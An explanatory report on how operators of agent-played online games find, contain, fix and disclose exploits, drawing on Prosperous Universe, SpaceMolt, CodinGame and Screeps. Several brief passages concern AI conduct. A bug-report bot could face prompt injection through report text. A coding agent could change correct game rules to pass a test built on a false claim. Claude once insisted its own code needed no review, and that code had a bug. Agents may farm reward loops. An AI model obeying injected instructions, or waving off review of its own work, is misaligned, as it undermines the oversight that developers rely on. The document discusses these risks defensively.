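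In May 2026, the developer of Prosperous Universe discovered an exploit by chance. The previous month, according to Prosperous Universe (2026), the developers had deleted accounts that existed only to vote in an in-game election and added a rule against "puppet accounts". Michi was checking more than ten accounts that seemed to belong to one person and found that one had an enormous amount of fuel in a ship's tanks.

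Michi's *Under Attack* describes the days that followed. Michi deleted the accounts, read through the code and found that players could create almost unlimited fuel with the feature for transferring several materials at once, then patched the bug.

Shortly afterwards, someone on Discord alerted Michi to a player who was buying and selling huge quantities of fuel on one of the game's exchanges. The player's company was only a few minutes old, so the fuel could not have been made by another duplicate account before the patch. There had to be a second exploit. Michi deleted that account too but couldn't find the flaw.

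The attacker returned on Tuesday, and Michi deleted another account. Early the next morning, before Michi reached the office, the attacker struck again, this time also using the money from the fuel market to buy up goods on other exchanges. Michi deleted the account, watched for suspicious new companies, and went through the events that the attack had left in the database. From these, Michi eventually worked out the method and reproduced it. The second exploit involved ship flights, which even a new company without a paid licence could make. After Michi patched it, there were no similar attacks before the post on 11 May.

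During the attacks, the game's fuel market maker created about 10 billion AIC, one of the game's currencies. A market maker is an automatic trader that keeps offers open on an exchange. *Measure and Adjust* (Michi, 2026) explained in June that these traders used fixed prices that only the developers could change, so the market maker presumably kept paying the same price however much fuel the attacker sold. Much of the money disappeared when Michi deleted the accounts. The rise in the money supply was visible but smaller than the developers had expected.

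Michi does not describe the attacker as an AI agent, say whether they used a script, or give the technical details of either flaw. A transfer of several materials can create goods if, for example, the server checks each line of the request against the same starting amount. A ship with 100 units of fuel could then send 100 units twice in one request, and both lines would pass.

The transfer feature was fairly new. In *Happy Holidays*, Michi (2025) described rebuilding the server in December so that every transfer used the new code, and Prosperous Universe (2026) planned to release the feature by the end of January. The flaw could have been available to players for about three months, but it is unclear whether the first release contained it.

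An automatic check that transfers don't create fuel would have caught the first exploit, and an hourly alert on the market maker's spending would probably have caught the second. Instead, the warnings came from an unrelated investigation and a message on Discord. Deleting accounts removed stolen money but didn't stop the attacker from opening another company. A temporary cap on the market maker's spending would have limited the damage while Michi searched for the cause.

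The investigation also depended on the events surviving after Michi deleted the attacker's account. Prosperous Universe stores every change to an object as an event, and Michi (2025) explains in *Freeing Up Space* that the server can rebuild the object by replaying those events. The server also stores periodic snapshots, so it only has to replay the events since the latest one.

By June, one object that signals other objects when to update had more than 720 million events. Michi (2026), in *Pruning the Past*, therefore described a test in which the server would keep ten days of snapshots for a few kinds of object and delete events older than the oldest snapshot. Michi had previously kept every event in case an update made the snapshots unusable. Ten days of company events would have been enough for the May investigation, since the attack was only hours old, but not for a loop that no one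 noticed for two weeks.

### Rebuilding the failure

To reproduce a failure reliably, a developer needs four things:

1. **The starting state.** This includes hulls, shields, ammunition, cooldowns and everything else that can affect what happens next. Until 26 March, battle damage and shield regeneration in SpaceMolt did not survive a server restart, so a replay from a saved state could have begun with the wrong hull or shield.
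2. **The random seed.** This is the number from which a program generates its apparently random results, and the same seed produces the same hits and misses. Each match should have its own seed, because otherwise a player elsewhere could use up one of the random numbers and change every later result.
3. **The server version.** The same commands can have different results after a release, so the developer has to run the old code and the old game data.
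4. **The commands, in order.** The record needs the tick of each command and its place within that tick.

Code Battles, a library for games between bots, saves each match as a single compressed file that includes the map, the version, the seed and the bots' decisions (*Source code for code_battles.battles*).

The developer loads the starting state, sends the recorded commands to a private copy of the server and, after every tick, compares a hash of the state with the hash from the original match. If the hashes first differ at tick 212, the record is missing something that affected that tick. The private server doesn't have to wait ten seconds between ticks. If it takes 50 milliseconds per tick, it can replay an hour of play in 18 seconds.

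Replay speed matters because developers often need many attempts. *Behind the Scenes* (cahaseler, 2026) describes a fault that froze SpaceMolt 17 minutes after every restart. The developers had to wait 17 minutes to test each possible fix, and cahaseler, one of the team, spent 24 hours on the problem while travelling. At 50 milliseconds a tick, a replay would have reached the same point in about five seconds, if the fault depended on the game's clock rather than on real time or heavy traffic.

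Testing a correction by replaying a match requires a log of commands, not only events. The Amazon Web Services guide *Event sourcing pattern* distinguishes a command, which asks for a change, from an event, which records a change that has happened. If the log contains the event "shield rises from 52 to 58", replaying it sets the shield to 58 even if the developer has since corrected the regeneration rule. Replaying the commands makes the server recalculate the shield with the current rule, which can show whether the correction works.

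Commands alone won't reliably reproduce a race condition, because they don't control the timing. In the earlier example of the sale and the rent, a test has to pause the sale after it reads the wallet, let the rent routine finish, and then let the sale continue. This limitation is serious for SpaceMolt, because faults of this general kind were the largest category when its developers grouped more than 300 fixes from six weeks.

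### Finding the shortest sequence

A recording may contain hundreds of irrelevant commands. Programmers can remove them with delta debugging, in which a program repeatedly deletes part of the sequence and checks whether the failure still occurs.

Suppose a recording of the April lockout has 512 commands, but only the attack that starts the battle and the `mine` command that follows matter. The program replays each half separately and keeps the half that still causes the lockout. If the two commands always land in the same half, the program isolates them in eight rounds, using at most 16 replays. If they land in different halves, neither half causes the lockout alone, so the program tries deleting smaller blocks and then single commands. It stops when deleting any one of the remaining commands prevents the lockout.

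The developer has to define the failure carefully. For an endless fight, the definition should require 1,000 ticks without a new low and that hits keep landing. Without the second condition, the program shortening the sequence could delete the command that starts the attack and leave two idle ships, which never reach a new low either. For a reward loop, the shortest sequence should be a single profitable cycle.

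The shortened sequence becomes a regression test, which the developers run before each release. For the lockout, the test would start a battle, send `mine`, and check that the server returns `in_battle` and still accepts a combat command. The developers should first run it on the faulty version to make sure it fails there. SpaceMolt likewise requires its coding agents to reproduce a bug with a failing test before fixing it.

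A test that relies on a random seed can become useless without anyone noticing. If a later release adds one random roll at the start of a fight, the same seed will produce different hits, and the fight may no longer reach the faulty code. Specifying the hits and misses in the test is safer.

Regression tests also have limits, because a test of one path through the code doesn't protect the others. cahaseler has Claude write a regression test for every bug that reaches players, and wrote in March that the same class of bug eventually stops recurring. But on 11 April, according to SpaceMolt, the developers needed three fixes in a row for unprotected reads of player data, because each fix revealed another place that the previous one had missed. A similar fault crashed the server on 20 April.

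### Why not run the language model again?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same agent in the same position may send a different command. That changes the server's next reply, and the two runs diverge. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. On a public server, the operator usually doesn't have the outside participant's prompt or notes, but does have every command the agent sent.

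Running the model again also makes it harder to test a fix. Suppose an agent triggers a bug in 30% of runs. Three good runs after a code change are weak evidence of a fix, because there is a 34% chance of getting them with the bug still there. It takes nine good runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the fault doesn't depend on timing, one replay of a complete recording is enough, and there are no model fees.

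A replayed recording sends the same commands whatever the server replies, so it can't show how an agent will react to the corrected server. If the server now returns `in_battle`, the developer still needs new runs with a live model to find out whether agents fight, flee or keep trying to mine.

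## From an outsider's report to a released fix

Outside participants find many of the faults an operator has to fix, but their reports can be mistaken or dishonest. After receiving a report, the operator has to decide whether it is true and urgent (triage), limit the damage (containment), repair the fault, review and release the repair, and tell players about it.

Only game accounts can post on SpaceMolt's in-game forum, so agents report faults there and their owners use Discord. The developer cahaseler also runs two players, a trading and manufacturing group called Ironlight Combine and a lone explorer called DriftMiner-7. When either runs into a fault, cahaseler asks it for a structured report and pastes that into a session with Claude, which investigates and writes a fix. The process can take less than an hour.

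A player's report can contain information that an error log lacks. cahaseler gives the example of a player who tried to sell 50 units of refined titanium, got no error message and lost the cargo. A log might record a failed operation without showing that the goods had vanished.

The player's explanation of the cause is less useful. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), says that when people used AI to rewrite their reports about a software project called Pi, the reports usually contained a real problem, but it was buried under confident guesses about the cause and the fix. Ronacher wants only the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error or log. For a game, the tick and the server version would also help.

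Reports should separate observations from theories. The SpaceMolt agents that thought they were trapped in hyperspace were wrong, but their commands had timed out, so an operator who rejected the whole report as a hallucination would have missed a real fault.

### SpaceMolt's bug bot and false reports

SpaceMolt's bug-fixing bot takes its reports from a Discord channel. SpaceMolt says the bot processed 51 threads between 17 and 27 April, and that fixes for 33 of them reached players. The developers say it's no faster than a human, but it runs around the clock and fixes faults that nobody would otherwise have got round to.

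The other 18 threads could have been false reports, duplicates, questions or faults that were too difficult to fix, so these figures don't measure the bot's accuracy. SpaceMolt also doesn't report how many of the 33 fixes needed further repair.

The developers require a coding agent to reproduce a bug with a failing test, which gives some protection against invented reports. But the agent can also base a test on a false claim. Suppose a mining laser correctly produces 10 units of ore and a player insists that it should produce 20. The agent could write a test that requires 20, see it fail, and then change the laser so that it passes. The test only shows how the server behaves, so someone still has to decide whether the behavior the player asked for is correct.

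SpaceMolt leaves that decision to people when a player openly asks for a new feature. A separate bot sorts the requests and can mark one as a duplicate or ask for more information, but a human must approve any decision to accept or reject a request before code is written. A manipulative player would therefore have a better chance of getting a rule changed by reporting it as a bug.

The number of reports is weak evidence too. One owner with 200 characters can file the same complaint 200 times, and unrelated agents can make the same mistake, as they did when they misread the word "token". An operator should instead count how many times someone has reproduced the fault independently.

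A report can also contain instructions aimed at the AI that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. *We fix small bugs by dropping a 🩀 in Slack* (Orlando, 2026) describes a bot that turns messages in a company's internal chat into proposed code changes. Read-only access stops the bot from altering the systems it investigates, but it could still copy private data into a web request or public code, so the company controls where it can send data. A game's bug bot needs similar limits if it can see private player data, because any stranger can write to it.

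Another risk is that Patch, the Claude agent that posts on SpaceMolt's forum on the developers' behalf, might confirm a hallucinated bug, and other agents would then act on the false information. cahaseler reads every post before Patch publishes it, and supervises Patch more closely than the agents that write code, because tests can catch coding mistakes but only human review checks forum posts.

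### Containment, and a contest that lasted four hours

An operator can often stop the damage before understanding the cause. In the earlier example of the 4,000-credit missions, 100 agents made 2.4 million credits an hour. If the developers were asleep for eight hours, the agents would make 19.2 million. Disabling three missions would stop this and barely affect honest players, whereas shutting down a server with 1,200 players connected would keep all of them from playing until it came back up.

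Pausing the whole server makes more sense when copied goods or false money are already spreading through the market, because every further trade makes the damage harder to undo. It also makes sense when the fault threatens saved data.

Restarting a server is quick, but it doesn't help if the server reloads the cause of the problem. According to SpaceMolt, one player's 2,300 distress calls filled the server's memory, and each restart then reloaded about 65,000 abandoned missions. The developers had to stop new missions from piling up and delete the old ones.

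A short contest leaves less time for such mistakes. CodinGame (2018) describes two failures during a four-hour contest on its website, where programmers write bots that compete against each other. In the contest's game, Legends of Code and Magic, bots spend a resource called mana to play cards.

A few minutes into the contest, a participant reported that a bot with one mana had summoned a creature that required six, leaving the bot with −5 mana. Thibaud Jobert, CodinGame's community manager, didn't believe it until he watched the replay. The program that enforced the rules stopped checking a bot's later actions if the bot passed first. CodinGame's test bots had tried to summon creatures when they didn't have enough mana, but never after passing.

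Shuffling the test bots' actions would probably have exposed the bug. If a list contains a pass and an unaffordable summon in random order, the pass comes first half the time, so the chance that ten such lists all fail to expose the bug is 1 in 1,024. CodinGame fixed the bug quickly, and only a few players were affected.

The contest also had a database problem that took much longer to fix. A panel on the website requested each player's recent battles every three seconds. During the contest, the database switched to a slower way of finding them, and each request took about 50 times as long. Requests piled up and delayed the matches that determined the rankings, so more players waited with the panel open, which produced more requests.

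CodinGame first changed the panel to send a request only every 20 seconds. This would have removed 85% of its requests, but it had almost no effect because players had to reload the page to get the change. Reducing the number of ranking matches didn't solve the problem either. CodinGame finally solved it by limiting the database query to 500 battles, which caused the database to use a faster method. The contest was nearly over by the time the backlog cleared.

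A limit on the server takes effect immediately, but a limit in the client doesn't reach players until they update. The delay can be even longer for agents, whose owners may leave the same script running for months. Refusing a command at the server is therefore the faster way to stop it.

### Fixing the rule, the code or the documentation

The distress command worked as specified, so its main flaw was in the rule. The new limit of one call an hour wouldn't be enough alone against a swarm. If 200 characters each called once an hour and every call still created 25 missions, they would create 120,000 missions a day, nearly twice as many as had overwhelmed the server.

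SpaceMolt therefore made several other changes. A call now reaches players within five jumps instead of eight, and a player can't accumulate copies of the same call. The server also stores each mission's expiry date where the database can search for it quickly, so it no longer has to read the whole table to find and clean up expired missions.

A rule change can also remove the state in which a fault occurs. On 15 March, SpaceMolt fixed a bug that left factions' buildings permanently inactive after a restart, and reactivated nine of them. Later that day it fixed another bug with the same effect, recovered the remaining buildings, and made new ones work as soon as players built them. Without a construction period, a building can't get stuck partway through it. The patch notes don't give this as the reason for the change, and the game loses something if the delay served a purpose.

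Sometimes only the documentation is wrong. SpaceMolt's guide described a message sent on every tick, but the server had stopped sending it in version 0.200.0. After a player reported this, Claude removed the description and added a test to keep it from returning. Such an error can waste a lot of traffic on a server for agents, because programs may keep checking for a message that never comes.

Correcting the code doesn't repair data the fault has already damaged. An automated reformatting of SpaceMolt's galaxy files removed a field from 1,908 locations. Nobody noticed until a player asked why the map was missing data, and the developers had to restore the field.

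Repeated fixes in the same place can point to a deeper problem. Cloudflare's *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count* describes a bot that tried to fix a series of related bugs by repeatedly changing one condition in the code of Astro, a tool for building websites. Cloudflare treats such failures as a sign that the surrounding code is confusing, poorly documented or undertested. SpaceMolt's three consecutive fixes for unprotected player data on 11 April may have pointed to a similar problem.

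### Three human approvals, but little human reading

By late April, a change to SpaceMolt's server went through these steps, according to SpaceMolt:

1. Automatic checks on the developer's computer look for formatting mistakes and common errors.
2. A command called `/ship-it` runs the tests and has two Claude agents review the change. One looks for risks such as lost data, simultaneous operations and effects on the economy. The other checks that any new or altered player command works consistently in nine places, including WebSocket, HTTP, MCP and the help text.
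3. A person reads the two reviews and approves a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code.
4. Automatic tests run again, some of them with a real database.
5. A person merges the change into the shared code.
6. A program adds it to a list of changes waiting for release. A person reads the list and approves the release, which triggers one more round of tests before the new version goes live.

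People approve each change three times, but they hardly read the code. Most of the team don't know Go, the language Claude writes it in. At step 3, the approver usually glances at the reviews and types "go", and at step 6 the developers read descriptions of the changes. They mainly check whether they want the change. cahaseler also checks Claude's plan for design problems before Claude writes any code.

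Extra reviewers add less protection when they share the same blind spots. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of faults, all three will miss only 0.8%. If they always miss the same faults, the figure remains 20%. SpaceMolt uses Claude to write the code, the tests and the reviews, so its figure probably lies between these extremes.

The author of a change is a particularly poor judge of it. cahaseler recalls Claude insisting that a 13-line change needed no further review because Claude had just written it, but the review found a bug. Claude also begins to forget instructions and earlier decisions after about 300,000 tokens of conversation and can bring back a bug it has already fixed, which is a good reason to review a change in a new session.

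The team records lessons in a file of instructions that each new Claude session reads. One rule forbids using the database while holding the server's main lock, because a slow database would then delay everything else. As of late April, no automatic tool enforced these rules.

Reviewing changes also can't reveal a fault in code that nobody is changing. SpaceMolt used to save every online player's total playing time about once a minute. With more than 1,000 players, this produced bursts of over 200 simultaneous database writes, which caused an outage on 23 April. The developers fixed it by changing one `true` to `false`. Two AI reviewers and a human approval could not have prevented the outage, because the code was older and had become a problem only as traffic grew. A test with 1,200 simulated players might have caught the fault, but the team had no such test.

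### The failed wreck repair of 8 April

On 7 April, SpaceMolt let players see the names of ship modules in a wreck and take all of them at once. But after a restart, the modules appeared blank and players couldn't take them. Version 0.266.4, released the next day, was supposed to fix this.

The fix contained a deadlock. While the server was starting, one routine held the main lock and loaded the saved galaxy. It called the new code to repair the wrecks, and that code tried to take the same lock. Go doesn't let a routine take such a lock again while it still holds it, so the routine waited for itself forever and the server couldn't finish starting.

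The only note for version 0.266.5 was "Fix server issue". The fix evidently didn't work, because version 0.266.6, also released on 8 April, was a full revert "to bring the server back". A working version of the wreck changes followed on 10 April.

A comment elsewhere in the same file had warned about this exact deadlock. The developers think a human reviewer might have noticed it, while an AI reviewer that saw only the changed lines would not. A test that started the server with a damaged wreck in its database should also have caught the fault, but without one the test would probably have passed because there was nothing to repair.

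When a new release breaks a server, reverting the release usually restores service sooner than trying to correct it. Suppose a correction takes 30 minutes and works half the time, while a revert takes 10 minutes and always works. Trying the correction first, and reverting if it fails, means an average of 35 minutes offline instead of 10. After a revert, the developers can finish the correction while people play.

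A revert can bring back old faults. SpaceMolt's notes for 10 April list the readable module names and easier looting again, which suggests that the revert had also removed the changes of 7 April. The fix for the permanent `action_pending` lockout came out between those two releases, and it is unclear from the notes whether the revert removed it too. Operators should therefore run regression tests after reverts as well as new releases.

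A revert also leaves the saved data unchanged. If the faulty version has already given out credits or deleted goods, the old code will run on the damaged data. That was probably not a serious problem on 8 April, when the new version got stuck during start-up.

### Void the results or compensate the players

When a fault affects matches between bots, the operator can rerun them because the programs still exist. CodinGame ranks a bot by running new matches after its owner submits it, so it could replace the affected results by rerunning the matches under the corrected rules. CodinGame doesn't mention voiding any results or rerunning any matches because of the mana bug.

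Rerunning matches takes time, especially when the ranking system can get stuck. On CodinGame, when two bots waiting for a ranking played each other, some of their matches counted for only one of them. So a bot could play many matches without getting closer to a ranking, and CodinGame had found no obvious solution.

A shared galaxy can't be rerun this way. Restoring yesterday's saved state would erase an exploit's profits, but also everything honest players had done since. If the operator can trace the gains, removing them from the accounts involved is less disruptive. If not, it may be fairer to let the results stand and compensate the players who lost out.

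On 13 March, SpaceMolt compensated players whose ships pirates had destroyed while its combat warnings were broken. In version 0.221.0, it promised a replacement to everyone who had lost a ship this way that day, except for starter ships. Players received the new ship at their home base when they next logged in, so an agent didn't have to know about the offer or file a claim.

Some of those players would have lost their ships even with a warning, but identifying them would have meant guessing how each player would have reacted. Replacing every ship was much simpler. The offer covered only ships lost during the fault, and the same release fixed the warnings, so players could not benefit from losing ships on purpose after reading about the offer.

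The notes include a promise of new ships but don't mention lost cargo or modules, or how insured players were compensated. A player who received both an insurance payout and a new ship would have profited from the fault. An operator can avoid this by subtracting any insurance payment from the compensation.

The release also changed the rule that had made the missing warnings so harmful. Pirates now wait about 30 seconds between deciding to attack and starting the fight, which gives a player who hears their radio announcement roughly three ticks to escape.

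### When to publish the details

Publishing the details of a flaw before it is fixed helps players protect themselves but also teaches others how to exploit it. An operator can reduce the risk by telling players which feature to avoid without describing how the exploit works. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and set a date for publishing it, so that the developer has time to fix it but can't ignore it forever.

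The right time to publish details of a fixed flaw depends partly on where the software runs. A release on SpaceMolt's central server protects every player at once. If the flaw is in a program on players' own computers, or in open-source code that others run on private servers, people with old versions remain exposed. Even with a central server, published details might lead someone to a similar flaw that the developers have missed. Prosperous Universe had a second fuel exploit shortly after its developer patched the first, and the developer kept the technical details of both private.

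SpaceMolt usually publishes patch notes with each release but sometimes explains the cause of a fault much later. Its 8 April notes included almost nothing about the failed wreck repair, and SpaceMolt explained the deadlock 19 days later. For an ordinary fault, it seems reasonable to publish a short notice on the day and a full explanation afterwards, as long as players know what has changed for them.

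The finder of a flaw and the game's operator can disagree about how serious it is, as happened with Screeps: World, a strategy game that people play by writing JavaScript. Isaac King, who publicized the flaw, said that it could let another player take control of someone's computer. According to Outlook Respawn's *Screeps*, King pointed out that someone had raised similar concerns on GitHub in July 2024, and that a developer had replied that they did "not see this as a serious security threat".

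The developers called King's public account "clickbait exaggeration" and "malicious defamation". They argued that an attack required "highly specific, deliberate actions" by the user, that the version sold on Steam ran in a secure sandbox, and that nobody had used the flaw to cause harm in ten years. They still released a patch within 24 hours of the story going viral. Kotaku reports that they said this was to protect their players and their "own reputation".

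King maintained that ordinary interactions in the game could be enough to compromise a computer. King had also reported the game to Steam, the shop that sells it, and said that Valve, Steam's owner, ignored the report. A user on the official Screeps Discord claimed that someone had exploited the flaw, which contradicts the developers' account.

Neither side's evidence about past harm is strong. Victims of a hidden attack may never notice it, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove there were no attacks. The claim on Discord is one user's word. But the developers didn't need to settle this before acting. They released a patch within a day, so the work of fixing the flaw in 2024 would probably have been small compared with the harm if King was right.

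### Reward or punish the finder

Operators have treated the people who find flaws very differently, depending mostly on what those people did next:

| Case | What the finder did | How the operator responded |
|---|---|---|
| CodinGame's mana bug | Reported it during the contest | Fixed it and quoted the report in a public account |
| Flaw in Screeps: World | Publicized it | Disputed how serious it was, then patched it |
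| Computing power in Screeps | Used the flaw to gain an advantage | Banned players who used it |
| Fuel in Prosperous Universe | Sold huge amounts of illegitimate fuel | Deleted the accounts and patched the flaws |
| SpaceMolt's Kurarin swarm | Destroyed its own ships for free modules | Removed the reward, and the swarm kept playing |

The Screeps bans came after the developers noticed that one of their servers had slowed down. Their *Important Community Update Regarding Recent Events* explains that some players had found a way to take more than their share of the computing power that runs everyone's code. This put all the other players at a disadvantage, which made a ban easier to justify than it would have been for a harmless trick.

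Intent is harder to judge when the player is an agent. The agent may have repeated an action because the action earned rewards, without its owner knowing, and a script can keep exploiting a flaw long after its owner has stopped watching. An operator can suspend the affected accounts and ask the owner to explain before imposing a permanent ban. Moving the profits to other accounts, or starting again after a warning, is better evidence of intent than many repetitions.

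Honest finders also need to know how much testing is allowed. To show that a one-time reward can be collected twice, an agent has to collect it twice. An operator could allow this if the agent then stops, reports the flaw and leaves the extra credits unspent. A separate test server would be safer, because agents could repeat a suspected exploit there without affecting anyone.

A reward for reporting may not compete with the profit from staying quiet. Suppose an exploit would earn *G* credits, the operator has a chance *q* of catching the player and taking the money back, and a ban would cost the player accounts worth *L*. The expected profit is

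(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*.

The swarm of 100 agents in the mission example would make 19.2 million credits in eight hours. If the operator has a 75% chance of catching the swarm and recovering the credits, and new accounts cost almost nothing, the expected profit is 4.8 million. A reward for reporting the loop that matched this profit would have been a sixth of the 28.8 million credits SpaceMolt reported in circulation in February. If the operator noticed the loop within an hour, with the same chance of recovering the credits, the expected profit would fall to 600,000.

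Rewards can also attract many bad reports, since an agent can write hundreds of them with little effort. Paying only for the first report of each fault that the operator can reproduce would discourage duplicate and made-up reports. Public recognition or a cosmetic item might be a better reward than in-game credits, because it doesn't give the finder an economic advantage over other players.
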